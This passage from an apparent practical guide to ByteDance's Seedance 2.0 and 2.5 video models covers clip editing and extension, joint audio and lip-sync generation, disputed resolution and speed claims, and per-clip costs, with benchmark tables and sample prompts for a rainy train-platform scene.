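The two Seedance versions kept the clothes best, but Alibaba's Wan 3.0 produced a much closer likeness. Seedance 2.5 was no better than 2.0 at replacing people. The first two rows come from only 22 or 23 videos, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

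In the same study, Seedance 2.0 scored 0.751 for likeness when it generated new videos from portraits. The comparison is rough because the people and scenes were different, but the drop to 0.500 suggests that the old face in the source video still influences the new one. If the exact face matters more than the exact performance, generating the scene again with the new portrait may work better. For a new person in the original costume, Wan 3.0 is worth trying, as long as someone checks the clothes afterward.

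### When nothing changes, or too much does

ByteDance reports that all the models it tested sometimes fail to make an edit and sometimes change things outside the edited area. The outside tests include examples of both. Li and colleagues show a clip in which Seedance 2.0 kept the old background instead of replacing it. In another, Seedance 2.5 changed the person as requested but also put the dress from the reference picture under a jacket that was supposed to stay unchanged.

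Long and colleagues describe a clip in which Seedance 2.0 failed to remove yellow corn kernels from a bowl and added red beans that nobody had asked for. They also found that the leading commercial models tend to restyle the whole picture when asked to restyle just one area, such as a wall.

If Seedance 2.0 doesn't make an edit, the prompt may not identify the target clearly enough. In a scene with several people, "the bearded man in the blue uniform, on the right" is safer than "the man". Testing the instruction on its own can show whether other edits were interfering.

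If the edit causes unwanted changes, the user can first try cropping the reference image, in this case at the neck. If the problem remains, they can keep the original shots and insert only the successful parts of the edited clip.

### Continuing a clip and extending it

ByteDance distinguishes two ways of adding footage. A continuation carries on the plot of an uploaded clip and may begin with a new shot. An extension lengthens the clip at either end without a visible join.

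To continue the umbrella scene, the model could cut to the inside of a train, where the woman shakes out her wet umbrella. It has to keep her recognizable and make the new shot follow from the story so far. An extension would instead have to begin in the same wide shot, with both people in the same positions, the same light, and the camera still pulling back at the same speed.

Matching speed is a large part of the difficulty in extending a clip. Suppose a train crosses the picture at 10 pixels per frame when the source clip ends. If the new footage starts with the train in the right place but moves it at 6 pixels per frame, the frames at the join line up, but the train seems to brake suddenly. A single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so the model has to estimate speed from several. For the same reason, using the last frame of the source as the first frame of a new clip often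 doesn't hide the join.

*Seedance 2.0* reports these results:

| | Task following (1–3) | Reference alignment (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation, Seedance 2.0 | 2.88 | 3.18 |
| Extension, Seedance 2.0 | 1.93 | 3.28 |
| Extension, Veo 3.1 | 2.78 | 3.44 |

None of the competitors could continue an uploaded clip, so the first row lists only Seedance 2.0. Extension was its weakest reference task. Only 31.82% of its extensions got full marks for task following, compared with 88.89% for Veo 3.1. If all the ratings were whole numbers, about 39% of Seedance's extensions got the lowest mark. Its extensions matched the source about as well as its continuations did, so many of them probably looked right but didn't work as extensions.

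The comparison isn't quite fair to Seedance because Veo 3.1 could extend only clips it had made itself. Seedance 2.0 accepts any uploaded video and can add a character from an image at the same time. Veo's figures are also consistent with a sample of only nine clips. Even so, the gap is large, and someone who already works in Veo has good reason to extend their clips there.

### Writing the extension prompt

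The BytePlus guide on fal recommends describing the source clip's last frame before describing anything new. An extension of the original umbrella scene could use this prompt:

> Extend @Video 1 forward by 5 seconds. Continue directly from its last frame in a wide shot at eye level, with the camera slowly pulling back. The woman stands on the left and the porter on the right, both under the open black umbrella. Keep the rain, the warm lamplight and the painted style. Then a train arrives from the right and stops behind them. There is one woman, one porter and one umbrella throughout.

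To add footage before a clip, the user describes the earlier events first, then the source clip's first frame as the state they lead to. According to the guide, "then connect to the source video" is too vague, because characters may appear too early, or the picture may reach the right state and then change again. If the scene should open on an empty platform, the user should specify in the prompt that the porter stays out of sight until the original clip begins.

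ByteDance lists three faults in continuations, and they are worth checking for in extensions too:

- **Color shifts.** The lamplight might turn from gold to orange. Comparing the frames on either side of the join makes this easy to see, and an editing program can often correct it.
- **Lost characters.** The porter might vanish when the train arrives, so the prompt should say where each person is.
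- **Duplicated characters.** A second woman in a red raincoat might step off the train. The last line of the prompt is there to prevent this, and the guide recommends similar wording.

Small errors can also build up, because each extension starts from the result of the previous one. If every extension made the picture 3% brighter, nobody would notice the first change, but after six extensions the picture would be 19% brighter. It therefore makes sense to compare each new piece with the original clip as well as with the previous piece.

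### The odds of a one-minute film

Suppose that the filmmaker wants a one-minute film and builds it from a 15-second clip and three 15-second extensions. If each attempt has a 31.82% chance of full marks, independent of the others, one good extension takes an average of

1 / 0.3182 ≈ 3.1 attempts

The chance that all three extensions work the first time is

0.3182³ ≈ 0.03, or 3%

At Veo 3.1's rate, the same calculation gives 70%.

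Retries make the film feasible if the user checks each extension before building on it. Three good extensions then take about 9.4 attempts, which cost about $42 at the $0.30 per second that *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports for one reseller. A user who generated all three before checking any, and started again whenever one was bad, would need about 93 attempts on average.

These are averages, so an extension can take more attempts than they suggest. The chance of having no good result is still 32% after three attempts at one extension and about 10% after six.

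The attempts probably aren't fully independent either. A quiet landscape is easier to extend than a crowd, and a clip that has failed five times is probably a hard one. If half of all clips had a success rate of 54% and the other half 10%, the overall rate would still be 32%, but the average number of attempts would rise to nearly six. After several failures, it is better to simplify the action or choose a different ending for the source clip than to keep trying.

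However, some films may not need full marks. A small jump at the join matters less if the editor can cover it with a close-up of the umbrella.

### Planning around a cut

The filmmaker can avoid most of these difficulties by cutting where one clip ends and the next begins. Viewers expect the angle, the distance and people's positions to change at a cut, so the motion no longer has to match exactly.

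ByteDance's continuation score suggests how much this helps. The average for task following was only 0.12 points below the maximum, and every clip that misses full marks loses at least one point, so at least 88% of the continuations must have got full marks. At that rate, three in a row would work the first time in 68% of cases. Task following doesn't cover everything, since a continuation can follow the plot and still have the wrong colors, but 68% is far higher than 3%.

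Another way is to generate each clip separately from the same reference images. The one-minute film would consist of four 15-second scenes, each with its own shot list. Because every scene starts from the original portraits, errors in one don't carry over to the next. The user can also redo the second scene without changing the third, whereas redoing one clip in a chain of extensions means regenerating every clip after it.

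Separate clips need more careful prompts, however, because the model has no information about how the previous scene ended. Each prompt has to mention the wet coat, the open umbrella and who is holding it. Background noise may also change abruptly at each cut. Music is easier to add once the clips are in order.

In the umbrella film, the first scene could end as the woman opens the umbrella. The second could begin with a close-up of train wheels, then show her climbing aboard. The close-up separates the shots of the characters' faces, which makes small differences between them harder to notice.

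Extension is still the right tool when a shot must be continuous, such as a long walk through a building or a dance that the audience should see in one take. It can also add a second or two to a shot that ends too early.

Seedance can also generate a bridge between two existing clips. Luma AI's sample prompt for version 2.0 joins three clips into one continuous 15-second video. The BytePlus guide recommends specifying what triggers the transition and how the camera moves through it. In its example, a red umbrella approaches the camera until it fills the picture, and its round edge becomes the metal ring of a gallery skylight. When an object fills the frame, there is little else to match. The guide warns that the bridge may not preserve the two original clips pixel for pixel, so the user should keep copies of both.

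Long films also have to be divided for editing. *CraftTrace* (2026), a study of editing complete videos, describes extracting the relevant clips and writing a prompt for each based on its content.

### Timestamps, green screens and repeated extension in version 2.5

Version 2.5 lets the user limit an edit to part of a clip. According to 张, in *字节跳动发布Seedance 2.5，单次生成翻倍至30秒，AIGC落地加速*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the user can change a character, an action, a sound or the plot within a chosen time range while the footage around it stays coherent. In the umbrella scene, where the woman's medium shot lasts from 4 to 8 seconds, a prompt could be:

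> Edit @Video 1. Only from 4 to 8 seconds, change the woman's smile to a look of surprise. Keep everything else in @Video 1 unchanged.

The BytePlus guide says timestamps aren't accurate to the frame, so the change might start slightly early or late. Choosing times that match cuts makes this less noticeable. Here, an early start would affect only the end of a wide shot, where the woman's face is small.

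The guide also advises allowing for an edit's side effects. In its example, the light on a wall changes from blue to orange between 4 and 7 seconds. The prompt allows the person's skin tone to change with it, because a strict instruction to change nothing else would have left the face lit in blue beside an orange wall.

ByteDance Seed also says version 2.5 is better at green-screen editing. Film crews shoot actors in front of a plain green background so that software can replace it later. *Sparkle* (2026) shows why simply pasting a person onto a new background looks wrong. The outline is often harsh, and the light on the person doesn't match the new scene. In one example, a man has the sun behind him, but his lighting hasn't changed and he casts no shadow on the table.

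According to 张, Seedance 2.5 keeps the person but regenerates the movement of their clothes, the rhythm of their walk and the lighting to suit the new place. An actor filmed in a studio with no wind could then appear on a windy platform with their coat flapping. However, services that refuse real faces would reject most such footage.

Li and colleagues tested background replacement, though not with green screens specifically. They measured how much more the result resembled the requested background than the old one. Seedance 2.0 scored 0.008, so its backgrounds were barely closer to the requested one than to the original. Version 2.5 scored 0.208, and its checklist score was 3.464 out of 4, up from 2.893 for 2.0. Of the five models, version 2.5 best preserved the faces of the people in front. Kling 4.0 changed the background more thoroughly, scoring 0.357, but preserved the faces less well.

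The other major change is that version 2.5 can extend a clip several times, which ByteDance says allows films of several minutes with consistent characters, settings and pace. In its example, a boy with a soccer ball runs through a subway train, and a 30-second extension follows him out of the door, across the platform and into the street.

Longer clips also mean fewer joins. A three-minute film needs 11 extensions at 15 seconds each, but only five at 30 seconds. ByteDance has published no success rate for extensions in version 2.5. If the rate were still 32%, all five extensions would work the first time in only about 0.3% of cases. A 50% chance of that would require a success rate of 87%, close to what Veo 3.1 achieved on its own clips.

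## Adding sound effects, speech and lip sync

Seedance 2.0 gives its clips a soundtrack unless the user turns it off. The soundtrack can contain speech, music, background noise and the sounds of things on screen, and the user can direct it through the prompt or with uploaded audio.

### What joint generation gains

Suppose the woman in the red raincoat walks across the wet platform. To add her footsteps to a finished video, a second model has to find the frame where each foot lands and work out what the shoe and the floor are made of. This is often possible, but if her feet slide along slightly above the paving, no frame fits the sound of a footstep. A model that makes picture and sound together can generate each landing and its splash at the same time.

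Speech gains more than sound effects do from generating audio and video together. Lips close for the sounds b, m and p, so in "Bring my umbrella" they have to close three times, at moments that depend on how fast the character speaks. If the picture is made first, the voice has to fit mouth movements that are already final. If the voice is made first, the lips can follow it, but the voice track can't include reactions to the picture, such as a gasp when the umbrella snaps open.

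*Improving Joint Audio-Video Generation with Cross-Modal Context Learning* (Ma, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that use attention to connect one stream for picture and one for sound. When someone speaks, the sound tokens usually attend most to the area around the mouth. Seedance 1.5 pro also used this two-stream design.

For this to work, the network has to match sounds to pictures from the same moment. Suppose a five-second clip has 31 layers of video latents and 124 audio tokens. Ma and colleagues multiply each audio token's position by 31/124, so audio token 40 gets position 10, the same as video layer 10. Each video layer can then attend only to the 12 audio tokens around its moment.

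But most of the picture has nothing to do with the sound. Ma and colleagues found that in Ovi, the open model that MAVIN builds on, background areas attended strongly to the last audio token, whatever it contained, and background sounds attended to random places in the picture. They added a few learned tokens to give such areas something neutral to attend to.

### Whether the two streams really inform each other

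A video of a guitarist with guitar music seems to show that picture and sound cooperate. But if the prompt says "guitar", each stream could have followed the prompt without any help from the other. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Co-Generation*, therefore left the deciding detail out. They define "intrinsic jointness" as the probability that sound and picture make the same choice when the prompt c leaves it open:

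J(c) = Pr(zₐ = zᵥ | c)

Here zₐ is the choice in the sound, such as a guitar, and zᵥ is the choice in the picture.

The team wrote prompts at three levels of detail, for example "musical instrument", "string instrument" and "guitar". They generated 100 clips per prompt with each of four open models, then used software to identify the instrument, animal or speaker in the picture and, separately, in the sound.

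Picture and sound sometimes match by chance. If half the videos show a guitar and half a flute, and the soundtracks are independently split the same way, the two agree in 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% of clips. To measure how often this happens, the team also paired each picture with the sound of a different clip from the same prompt. With the vaguest prompts, the real pairs from most models agreed barely more often than the shuffled ones. One clip showed cattle with the sound of chickens clucking, and another showed a zither with the sound of a flute.

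In a second test, the researchers gave only one stream the instrument's name. In LTX-2.3, the sound followed the picture 70% as often as when both streams had the name, but the picture followed the sound only 26% as often. Blocking attention between the streams made the two LTX models much worse but had little effect on the two JavisDiT models, which had hardly used the connection.

More training can improve the match between picture and sound. Jung and colleagues trained each stream to form internal features that also fit the other stream's content. On 524 vague prompts, this raised LTX-2.3's score for that match from 0.244 to 0.302 but slightly lowered picture and sound quality.

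The study didn't include Seedance, and it covered what makes the sound, not when the sound occurs. ByteDance has far more resources than most open projects, so Seedance 2.0 may well do better. Still, writing "a cow moos" instead of "a farm animal calls" takes no extra effort.

### Four ways to get a soundtrack

Seedance 2.0 automatically adds sound effects or music to its clips, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0*. The automatic sound is fine for a quick draft. Some products, including Cloudflare's, let users turn it off if they plan to add all the sound later.

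**A prompt can describe the sound effects and music.** ByteDance Seed's sample prompt for a video of hands touching different objects lists the scratch of frosted glass, the rubbing of plush fabric, taps on acrylic and the pinching of bubble wrap, and specifies no background music. Another prompt, for a sword fight, limits the sound to rain until the fight begins.

For a film made of several clips, "no music" is usually the better choice at this stage. ByteDance says the model generates music, effects and voices in parallel, but doesn't mention separate files for them, and music is hard to remove from a finished mix. Music also changes abruptly if the user later cuts the clip.

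The sound is stereo, so a train can seem to pass from one side of the listener to the other. Users can specify the direction in the prompt.

**Write the dialogue.** Cutout.Pro's *How to Use Seedance 2.0 Text to Video* recommends including the exact words. The prompt should also make clear who speaks them and in which language. Runware's *Multilingual video with Seedance 2.5*, a guide from a company that hosts the model, adds three pieces of advice that probably also suit version 2.0:

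- Name the accent as well as the language, as in "Seoul-accented Korean".
- Describe the delivery, such as "warm and unhurried".
- Write "No subtitles", because the model sometimes adds captions to speech on its own.

Spoken lines have to be short. English speakers average roughly 150 words a minute, so a four-second shot fits about ten words, or fewer if the speaker pauses.

Users can upload an audio file to guide rhythm, mood, dialogue or lip sync, according to Luma AI. They have to specify in the prompt which of these the file is for, because a recording of someone singing, for example, contains a voice, words, a melody and a beat. A real person's voice should be used only with their permission. A video can also supply a voice. In a sample prompt from Atlas Cloud, which also hosts the model, a man wakes his girlfriend in a tone and voice taken from "@video1".

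*Seedance 2.0* describes the match between picture and musical beat as strong but does not score it separately. At 120 beats a minute, a beat falls every half second, or 12 frames, so a cut that misses by a quarter of a second lands halfway between two beats. If the exact recording matters, the safest method is to add the original file in an editing program and adjust the cuts there.

### A conversation on the platform

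Suppose that the woman and the porter now talk. The user uploads the same three paintings as in the four-shot example, begins the prompt with the same sentences about them, and continues:

> It is night, with light rain. There are three shots with hard cuts between them, in the same painted style as the images. The woman is always on the left and looks right. The porter is always on the right and looks left. Nobody else appears.
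>
> 0–4s: A medium shot shows the porter alone. He holds out a closed black umbrella and says in English, in a low, slow voice with a Scottish accent: "You'll need this. The train is late."
>
> 4–8s: A medium shot shows the woman alone. She says in English, quickly and with a laugh: "Again? Then we'd better share it."
>
> 8–12s: A wide shot shows both. Nobody speaks, and their mouths stay closed. The woman opens the umbrella with a sharp snap, and rain drums on the fabric. A train horn sounds far away on the left.
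>
> The sound of steady rain on stone continues throughout. There is no music, and there are no subtitles.

Each speaker is alone in their shot, so only one mouth could move to each line. The wide shot has no dialogue because the model could easily animate the wrong face there. The lines are seven and six words long, which leaves time for the porter's slow delivery and the woman's laugh.

To have the woman answer in Japanese, the user would change the language in her shot and write the line in Japanese. Runware advises using only one language in each time range.

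The user could also upload a recording for the porter and write "@Audio 1 defines only the porter's voice. Ignore its words and background noise." It makes sense to try the scene without the recording first, because the model is much less reliable with voice references than with written descriptions.

### How good the sound is

ByteDance rates sound on three qualities, which *Seedance 1.5 pro* defines for the previous edition of the test. Audio quality covers clarity, realistic voices and the absence of faults such as cut-off sounds. Synchronization covers whether lips match speech and whether effects coincide with what happens on screen. A video scores lower on prompt following when a requested sound is missing or when someone speaks the wrong language or dialect.

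These are the scores for text-to-video in *Seedance 2.0*, all out of 5:

| | Quality | Synchronization | Prompt following |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clips | 3.63 | 3.75 | 3.56 |
| English speech | 4.17 | 4.17 | 4.25 |
| Singing and rap | 3.71 | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Chinese conversation, several speakers | 3.71 | 3.86 | 3.29 |
| Chinese dialects and accents | 2.82 | 3.64 | 2.91 |
| Off-screen voice | 3.29 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
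| Sounds of objects | 3.76 | 3.82 | 3.29 |
| Background sound | 3.78 | 3.56 | 3.89 |
| Two-channel audio | 3.43 | 4.00 | 3.29 |

No other company's model averaged above 2.92 on any of the three audio measures, so Seedance 2.0 has a larger lead in sound than in most aspects of the picture. Its usability rate was about 93% for both audio quality and synchronization. The rate for prompt following was 83.93%, so about one clip in six was rated below neutral.

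English speech is the safest choice. With dialects, the lips match reasonably well, but the speech itself scores below the middle of the scale. ByteDance reports that the model reproduces Sichuanese, Northeastern Chinese and Cantonese accurately in image-to-video, so less common dialects may explain much of the low average.

The sounds objects make are usually clear and well timed, but they are less often the ones the user asked for. If one effect is essential, such as the snap of the umbrella, leaving out less important ones may help.

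An off-screen voice is difficult because the model has to produce speech while everyone in view keeps their mouth still. The score of 2.86 is uncertain, though, because it could be an average over only seven clips, and the same category scored 3.75 in image-to-video. A user who needs a narrator can reduce the risk by choosing shots without faces, or can record the narration separately, since it doesn't have to match anyone's lips.

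### The claim of eight or more languages

*ByteDance Introduces Seedance 2.0 With Longer, Multi-Shot AI Video Generation* (ChatAI, 9 February 2026) attributes the claim of "phoneme-level lip-sync in more than eight languages" to ByteDance. A phoneme is a single speech sound, such as the b in "bring". The article is weak evidence because it also gives a maximum clip length of two minutes, eight times the real limit. Cutout.Pro also gives a figure of eight or more languages, citing the documentation for Dreamina, ByteDance's video app. ByteDance's launch announcement doesn't give the number of languages.

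Adobe lists eight languages for Firefly: English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, French, German and Portuguese. ByteDance's image-to-video tests cover seven, including Indonesian but not French or German. Together the lists contain nine languages, so the claim is plausible as a count of languages the model can speak. But ByteDance has published separate results for only seven, and its ratings apply to whole clips, so they can't confirm accuracy for each phoneme.

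The table shows the image-to-video scores, with those of Seedance 1.5 pro in brackets:

| | Quality | Synchronization | Prompt following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese conversation | 3.92 (2.25) | 3.42 (2.83) | 4.08 (3.08) |
| English | 4.00 (3.33) | 3.93 (3.13) | 4.20 (3.40) |
| Spanish | 4.14 (3.29) | 4.14 (3.14) | 4.00 (3.43) |
| Indonesian | 3.71 (3.14) | 3.71 (3.14) | 4.14 (3.00) |
| Portuguese | 3.50 (2.88) | 3.63 (3.13) | 3.63 (4.00) |
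| Japanese | 4.00 (3.13) | 3.63 (3.13) | 3.13 (3.63) |
| Korean | 3.75 (3.13) | 3.38 (3.00) | 3.38 (3.50) |

Audio quality and synchronization improved in every language, but clips in Japanese, Korean and Portuguese followed the user's prompt less closely than before.

The scores for these three languages probably come from eight clips each. If so, the Korean decline comes from one clip rated one point lower, which means nothing. The Japanese decline is a total of four points across the eight clips and deserves more attention. In text-to-video, the prompt-following score instead rose from 3.26 to 3.74 for "minority languages", which probably means foreign languages other than English.

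A user who doesn't speak the language used in a clip can't tell whether the character said the right words, and good lip sync makes a mistake more convincing. A fluent speaker should check the clip before the user publishes it.

### Copying a particular voice

Seedance 2.0 reproduces a character less accurately when it is given a voice recording along with the picture. Its score for task following drops from 2.80 to 2.29 out of 3, and its score for reference alignment drops from 3.18 to 2.37 out of 5. Kling 3 Omni, the only competitor that supports the combination, did slightly worse. ByteDance concludes that combining images and audio "remains a difficult problem".

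The alignment score covers the face and the voice together, so it doesn't show which one the model copied badly. A user can find out by testing the picture and the recording separately.

A reference video in which the character already speaks may work better, because it shows which voice belongs to which face. Seedance 2.0 accepts such videos, but none of the four models in ByteDance's comparison can combine a speaking character from a video with a different voice from an audio file.

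For a series with a recurring character, it may be easier to replace the generated voice with an actor's recording of all the lines. The actor has to match the timing of the lips, as in ordinary dubbing, but the voice stays the same in every clip.

### Distortion, noise and the wrong lips

ByteDance lists three faults in the sound of Seedance 2.0: distortion, noise, and lip-sync errors in scenes with several speakers. It doesn't report how often they occur.

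The last of these is consistent with the score of 3.86 for synchronization in Chinese conversations, up from 2.36 in the previous version, because an average that high still leaves room for some bad clips. Viewers notice at once when the porter's voice comes out of the woman's mouth. This may happen because of how attention links a voice to a mouth. With two faces in view, the network has two plausible places to attend to, and only the prompt determines which is right.

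If the wrong person's lips move, the simplest fix is to give each speaker a separate shot, as in the example. If the conversation has to stay in one wide shot, the user can describe the speaker by position and clothes, and say that the other person listens with a closed mouth. Light noise is often easy to reduce in an audio program, but the user usually has to generate the clip again if speech is badly distorted.

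### Changing the sound of a finished clip

In ByteDance's comparison, none of the models, including Seedance 2.0, could edit the audio of an existing video. If the picture is perfect but the porter says "plane" instead of "train", the user has to generate the shot again or dub the line. Dubbing works well here because the two words look similar on the lips apart from the p.

Version 2.5 changes this, because its edits within a chosen time range also cover sound. ByteDance Seed reports notably better audio quality as well. Runware treats a change of dialogue or language in a finished clip as an ordinary audio edit. For the conversation above, the prompt could be:

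> Edit @Video 1. Only from 4 to 8 seconds, replace the woman's line with: "Again? Then I'll walk home." Her lips match the new words. Keep her voice, the rain and everything else in @Video 1 unchanged.

The new line is one word shorter than the old one, so it should fit at the same pace. No ratings for this kind of edit seem to have been published yet, so it makes sense to keep a copy of the original soundtrack.

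Version 2.5 also supports more languages. Runware says it supports more than ten, and AdGreetz, another service that offers the model, says 11. In one of Runware's examples, a host gives the same welcome in six languages, with a separate two-second shot for each.

Since version 2.5 accepts audio without other files, a user could also upload a short recorded sketch with two voices, rain and a train horn, and have the model generate matching video. The user should still specify in the prompt which voice belongs to which character.

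## Resolution, speed and cost of a clip

In launch week, news sites wrote that Seedance 2.0 makes 2K video 30% faster, and one gave a maximum length of two minutes. ByteDance's technical report, *Seedance 2.0*, gives native resolutions of 480p and 720p, a length of 4 to 15 seconds and no speed figure. Resolution and length largely determine what a clip costs, so these differences affect a film's budget.

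### What the resolutions mean

The number in a name like 720p is the height of a widescreen picture in pixels. In an upright phone video it is the width, which is why *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives Seedance's sizes as 480 or 720 pixels "on the shorter edge". The model offers six aspect ratios, from 21:9 for a cinema look to 9:16 for phones. These are the usual sizes at 16:9, the shape of a television, plus the slightly wider cinema version of 2K:

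| Name | Width × height | Pixels per frame | Compared with 720p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480p | about 854 × 480 | 0.41 million | 0.44 times |
| 720p | 1280 × 720 | 0.92 million | – |
| 1080p | 1920 × 1080 | 2.07 million | 2.25 times |
| 2K in cinemas | 2048 × 1080 | 2.21 million | 2.4 times |
| 2K on computer monitors | 2560 × 1440 | 3.69 million | 4 times |
| 4K | 3840 × 2160 | 8.29 million | 9 times |

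Native resolution is the size at which the model generates the video. Upscaling enlarges the video afterward, using software that estimates the added pixels. If the letters on the porter's name badge are six pixels high at 720p, upscaling to 1080p makes them nine pixels high. But if the name was unreadable before, the software can't recover it and may produce sharp letters that don't spell anything.

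The distinction between native and upscaled resolution isn't always clear. A company could describe video enlarged by a refiner like the one in Seedance 1.0 as native, because the refiner is part of the same system.

### The claim of 2K video made 30% faster

The version with the clearest link to ByteDance appeared in the state-owned newspaper China Daily on 10 February, two days before the official announcement. Citing ByteDance's website, Cheng (2026) reports in *ByteDance launch of next-gen AI video model boosts Chinese tech stocks* that Seedance 2.0 can export content in 2K and, separately, that it generates output about 30% faster than Seedance 1.5.

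PetaPixel combines the two claims, writing that the model "can reportedly generate 2K video 30% faster than other models". That is a much bigger claim than Cheng's, which doesn't tie the speed to 2K and compares the model only with its predecessor.

ChatAI had published another version on 9 February. It also compares the model with the previous Seedance, but it gives the resolution as 1080p and credits the speed to RayFlow. ByteDance researchers published RayFlow in 2025 as a way to generate images in fewer steps, by giving each sample its own path between noise and picture. Something similar could well speed up a video model, but ByteDance doesn't mention it in its technical report on Seedance 2.0.

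ChatAI produced its article with AI assistance and named WaveSpeedAI, a company that sells access to the model, as its source. WaveSpeedAI's *Seedance 2.0 Coming Soon* advertises output of up to 2K, but it doesn't currently mention RayFlow or the 30% figure. WaveSpeedAI has edited the post since the launch, so an earlier version may have included both.

ByteDance Seed repeated neither number in its announcement of 12 February. Perhaps the company published them on a product page, and "export" meant that its app could enlarge a finished clip to 2K. Native 2K seems unlikely because, at 2560 by 1440 pixels, the model would have to process four times as many tokens as at 720p, and full attention would involve sixteen times as many pairs of tokens. A sparse design reduces that work, but it would be odd for ByteDance to achieve native 2K in February and then omit it from a technical report in April.

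The 30% figure is more believable but too imprecise to plan with. A clip that used to take five minutes would take 3 minutes 51 seconds if speed rose by 30%, or 3 minutes 30 seconds if generation time fell by 30%. It is also unclear what clip length and resolution the figure applies to, or whether it includes time in the queue.

### The claim of two-minute clips

The two-minute claim also comes from ChatAI, which described "up to two-minute, 1080p clips from a single prompt", again based on WaveSpeedAI's reporting. WaveSpeedAI's post now gives two lengths, "5-30+ seconds" in one list and 4 to 15 seconds in another, the second of which matches ByteDance's figure.

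The Decoder covered the same limited release and correctly gave the clip length as 4 to 15 seconds. It added that nobody yet knew what the model cost or how long a clip took to generate. The two-minute figure may refer to a film made from several clips, since eight 15-second clips add up to two minutes, but this is a guess.

### Resolutions on sale now

Several services now list higher resolutions for Seedance 2.0 than ByteDance's technical report does. Cloudflare's *Seedance 2.0* page includes an example at 1080p, and Runware sells 480p, 720p, 1080p and 4K. A video studio unaffiliated with ByteDance, which calls its site *Seedance 2.0*, advertises only 480p and 720p.

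It is unclear whether the larger sizes come from a later ByteDance update or from upscaling. Runware's prices are weak evidence that its 4K output is partly upscaled. Its 1080p costs about 2.6 times as much as 720p, roughly in line with the increase in pixels, but 4K costs only twice as much as 1080p for four times as many pixels.

WaveSpeedAI also sells a Turbo version that makes 720p and 1080p video almost as fast as 480p. A 1080p frame has five times as many pixels as a 480p frame, so Turbo probably generates a low-resolution video first and then enlarges it.

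It is also unclear whether version 2.5 outputs native 4K. The Next Web headlined its report *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model*, but the highlights in ByteDance Seed's launch post don't mention 4K. Anyone who needs 4K should check which resolutions a service offers before paying for a plan.

A user can check whether the 4K clip has more real detail than a 720p version by shrinking a frame to 720p, enlarging it again and comparing it with the original at full size. If hair, fabric and distant signs look the same in both, the larger file adds nothing that ordinary upscaling couldn't.

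For many purposes 720p is enough. On Arena, a website where people vote between clips from two unnamed models, Seedance 2.0 led the text-to-video ranking in April with 1,450 points at 720p. Google's Veo 3.1 had 1,371 points at 1080p, so Seedance would be expected to win about 61% of votes between the two. The Veo entry without the 1080p label scored 1,369, so the higher resolution made hardly any difference to voters. They were probably watching in small windows, though, and the difference would be easier to see on a cinema screen.

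### How long a clip takes

A clip takes minutes to generate. During the February test phase, CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, carried an article saying that a sequence of several shots with sound took about 60 seconds. The user who made a 15-second martial-arts scene at about the same time said it took five minutes. The independent studio mentioned above tells customers to expect one to five minutes for most videos, and up to 15 when the queue is busy or the inputs are complex. These times are broadly consistent, though none is a controlled measurement.

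After the launch, the wait for a clip depended far more on the queue than on the model's speed. *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 Hit a Wall*, a short news item about the shortage of computing power, reports that free users on services like Dreamina were thousands of places back in the queue and waited over two hours for one clip between 8 p.m. and midnight, China time. Paying subscribers waited 5 to 15 minutes. One free user, a journalist who requested a five-second clip, was number 90,985 in the queue, with an estimated wait of four hours. Two hours later, the estimate was another six hours.

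A 30% gain in speed makes little difference to waits this long. If generation falls from five minutes to three and a half but the queue takes two hours, the user saves just over 1% of the total time.

Retries increase both the wait and the price. A director who needs two attempts at each of four scenes waits eight times, for a total of 40 minutes if each wait is five minutes, or 16 hours if each is a two-hour queue.

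### What a clip costs

Soon after the launch, the reseller Higgsfield charged $0.30 per second at 720p with sound, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Other sellers are cheaper. WaveSpeedAI charges $0.60 for five seconds of image-to-video at 480p, twice that at 720p and three times that at 1080p. Runware charges $0.08 per second at 480p and $0.16 at 720p. For a 15-second clip, this works out as follows:

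| | 480p | 720p | 1080p | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgsfield | – | $4.50 | – | – |
| WaveSpeedAI | $1.80 | $3.60 | $5.40 | – |
| Runware | $1.20 | $2.40 | $6.15 | $12.45 |

The cheapest seller at one resolution isn't always the cheapest at another, as Runware costs less than WaveSpeedAI at 720p but more at 1080p.

A 480p draft is a cheap way to test a prompt, but the 720p version will be a new clip rather than a sharper copy, because the model starts from a different grid of noise. If a draft turns out unusually well, upscaling it may be better than generating the scene again.

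### The cost of a usable clip

Some clips are not worth keeping, so the average cost of a good clip is the price of one attempt divided by the success rate, as with extensions.

In ByteDance's text-to-video tests, Seedance 2.0 had a usability rate of 84.97% for following the prompt. At $4.50 per attempt, a usable clip costs an average of $4.50 / 0.8497, or about $5.30. Only 51.23% of clips scored 4 or more out of 5, so getting one of that standard takes almost two attempts on average and costs about $8.80. At Runware's price, the two averages are about $2.80 and $4.70.

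A user needs five attempts, which cost $22.50 at the higher price, to have at least a 95% chance of getting a clip rated 4 or higher.

These sums look at only one quality, and a finished clip needs several at once. It has to follow the prompt, move convincingly, look good, sound clear, match its sound to its picture and include the requested sounds. Seedance 2.0's usability rates for these six qualities range from 83.93% to 97.55%. If the six were independent of each other, the share of clips that pass on all of them would be

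0.8497 × 0.9755 × 0.9632 × 0.9375 × 0.9330 × 0.8393 ≈ 0.586

The average cost then rises to about $7.70, assuming faults are independent. They may not be. If the faults all fall on the same clips, the share that pass equals the lowest single pass rate, 83.93%, and a usable clip costs about $5.40. If every fault falls on a different clip, only 49.8% pass and the cost is about $9.00.

The higher standard, a score of 4 or more on all six qualities, is much more expensive to meet. Between 51% and 68% of clips reached that score on each quality. If the qualities were independent, 5.2% of clips would reach it on all six, and one 15-second clip would take about 19 attempts and cost about $86. The true cost is probably much lower, because a scene's difficulty tends to affect all six qualities together. The decimals in the rates also fit 326 clips for picture and 224 for sound, so the ratings don't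 all come from the same clips and the estimate is rough.

Users can lower the cost by accepting clips that are only partly usable. Someone who plans to add music and narration later can ignore most sound faults and judge clips on three picture qualities, which makes about 80% of them usable. An editor can also keep the good six seconds of a bad clip. But copying a dance or extending an existing shot is harder than ordinary text-to-video and will usually take more attempts.

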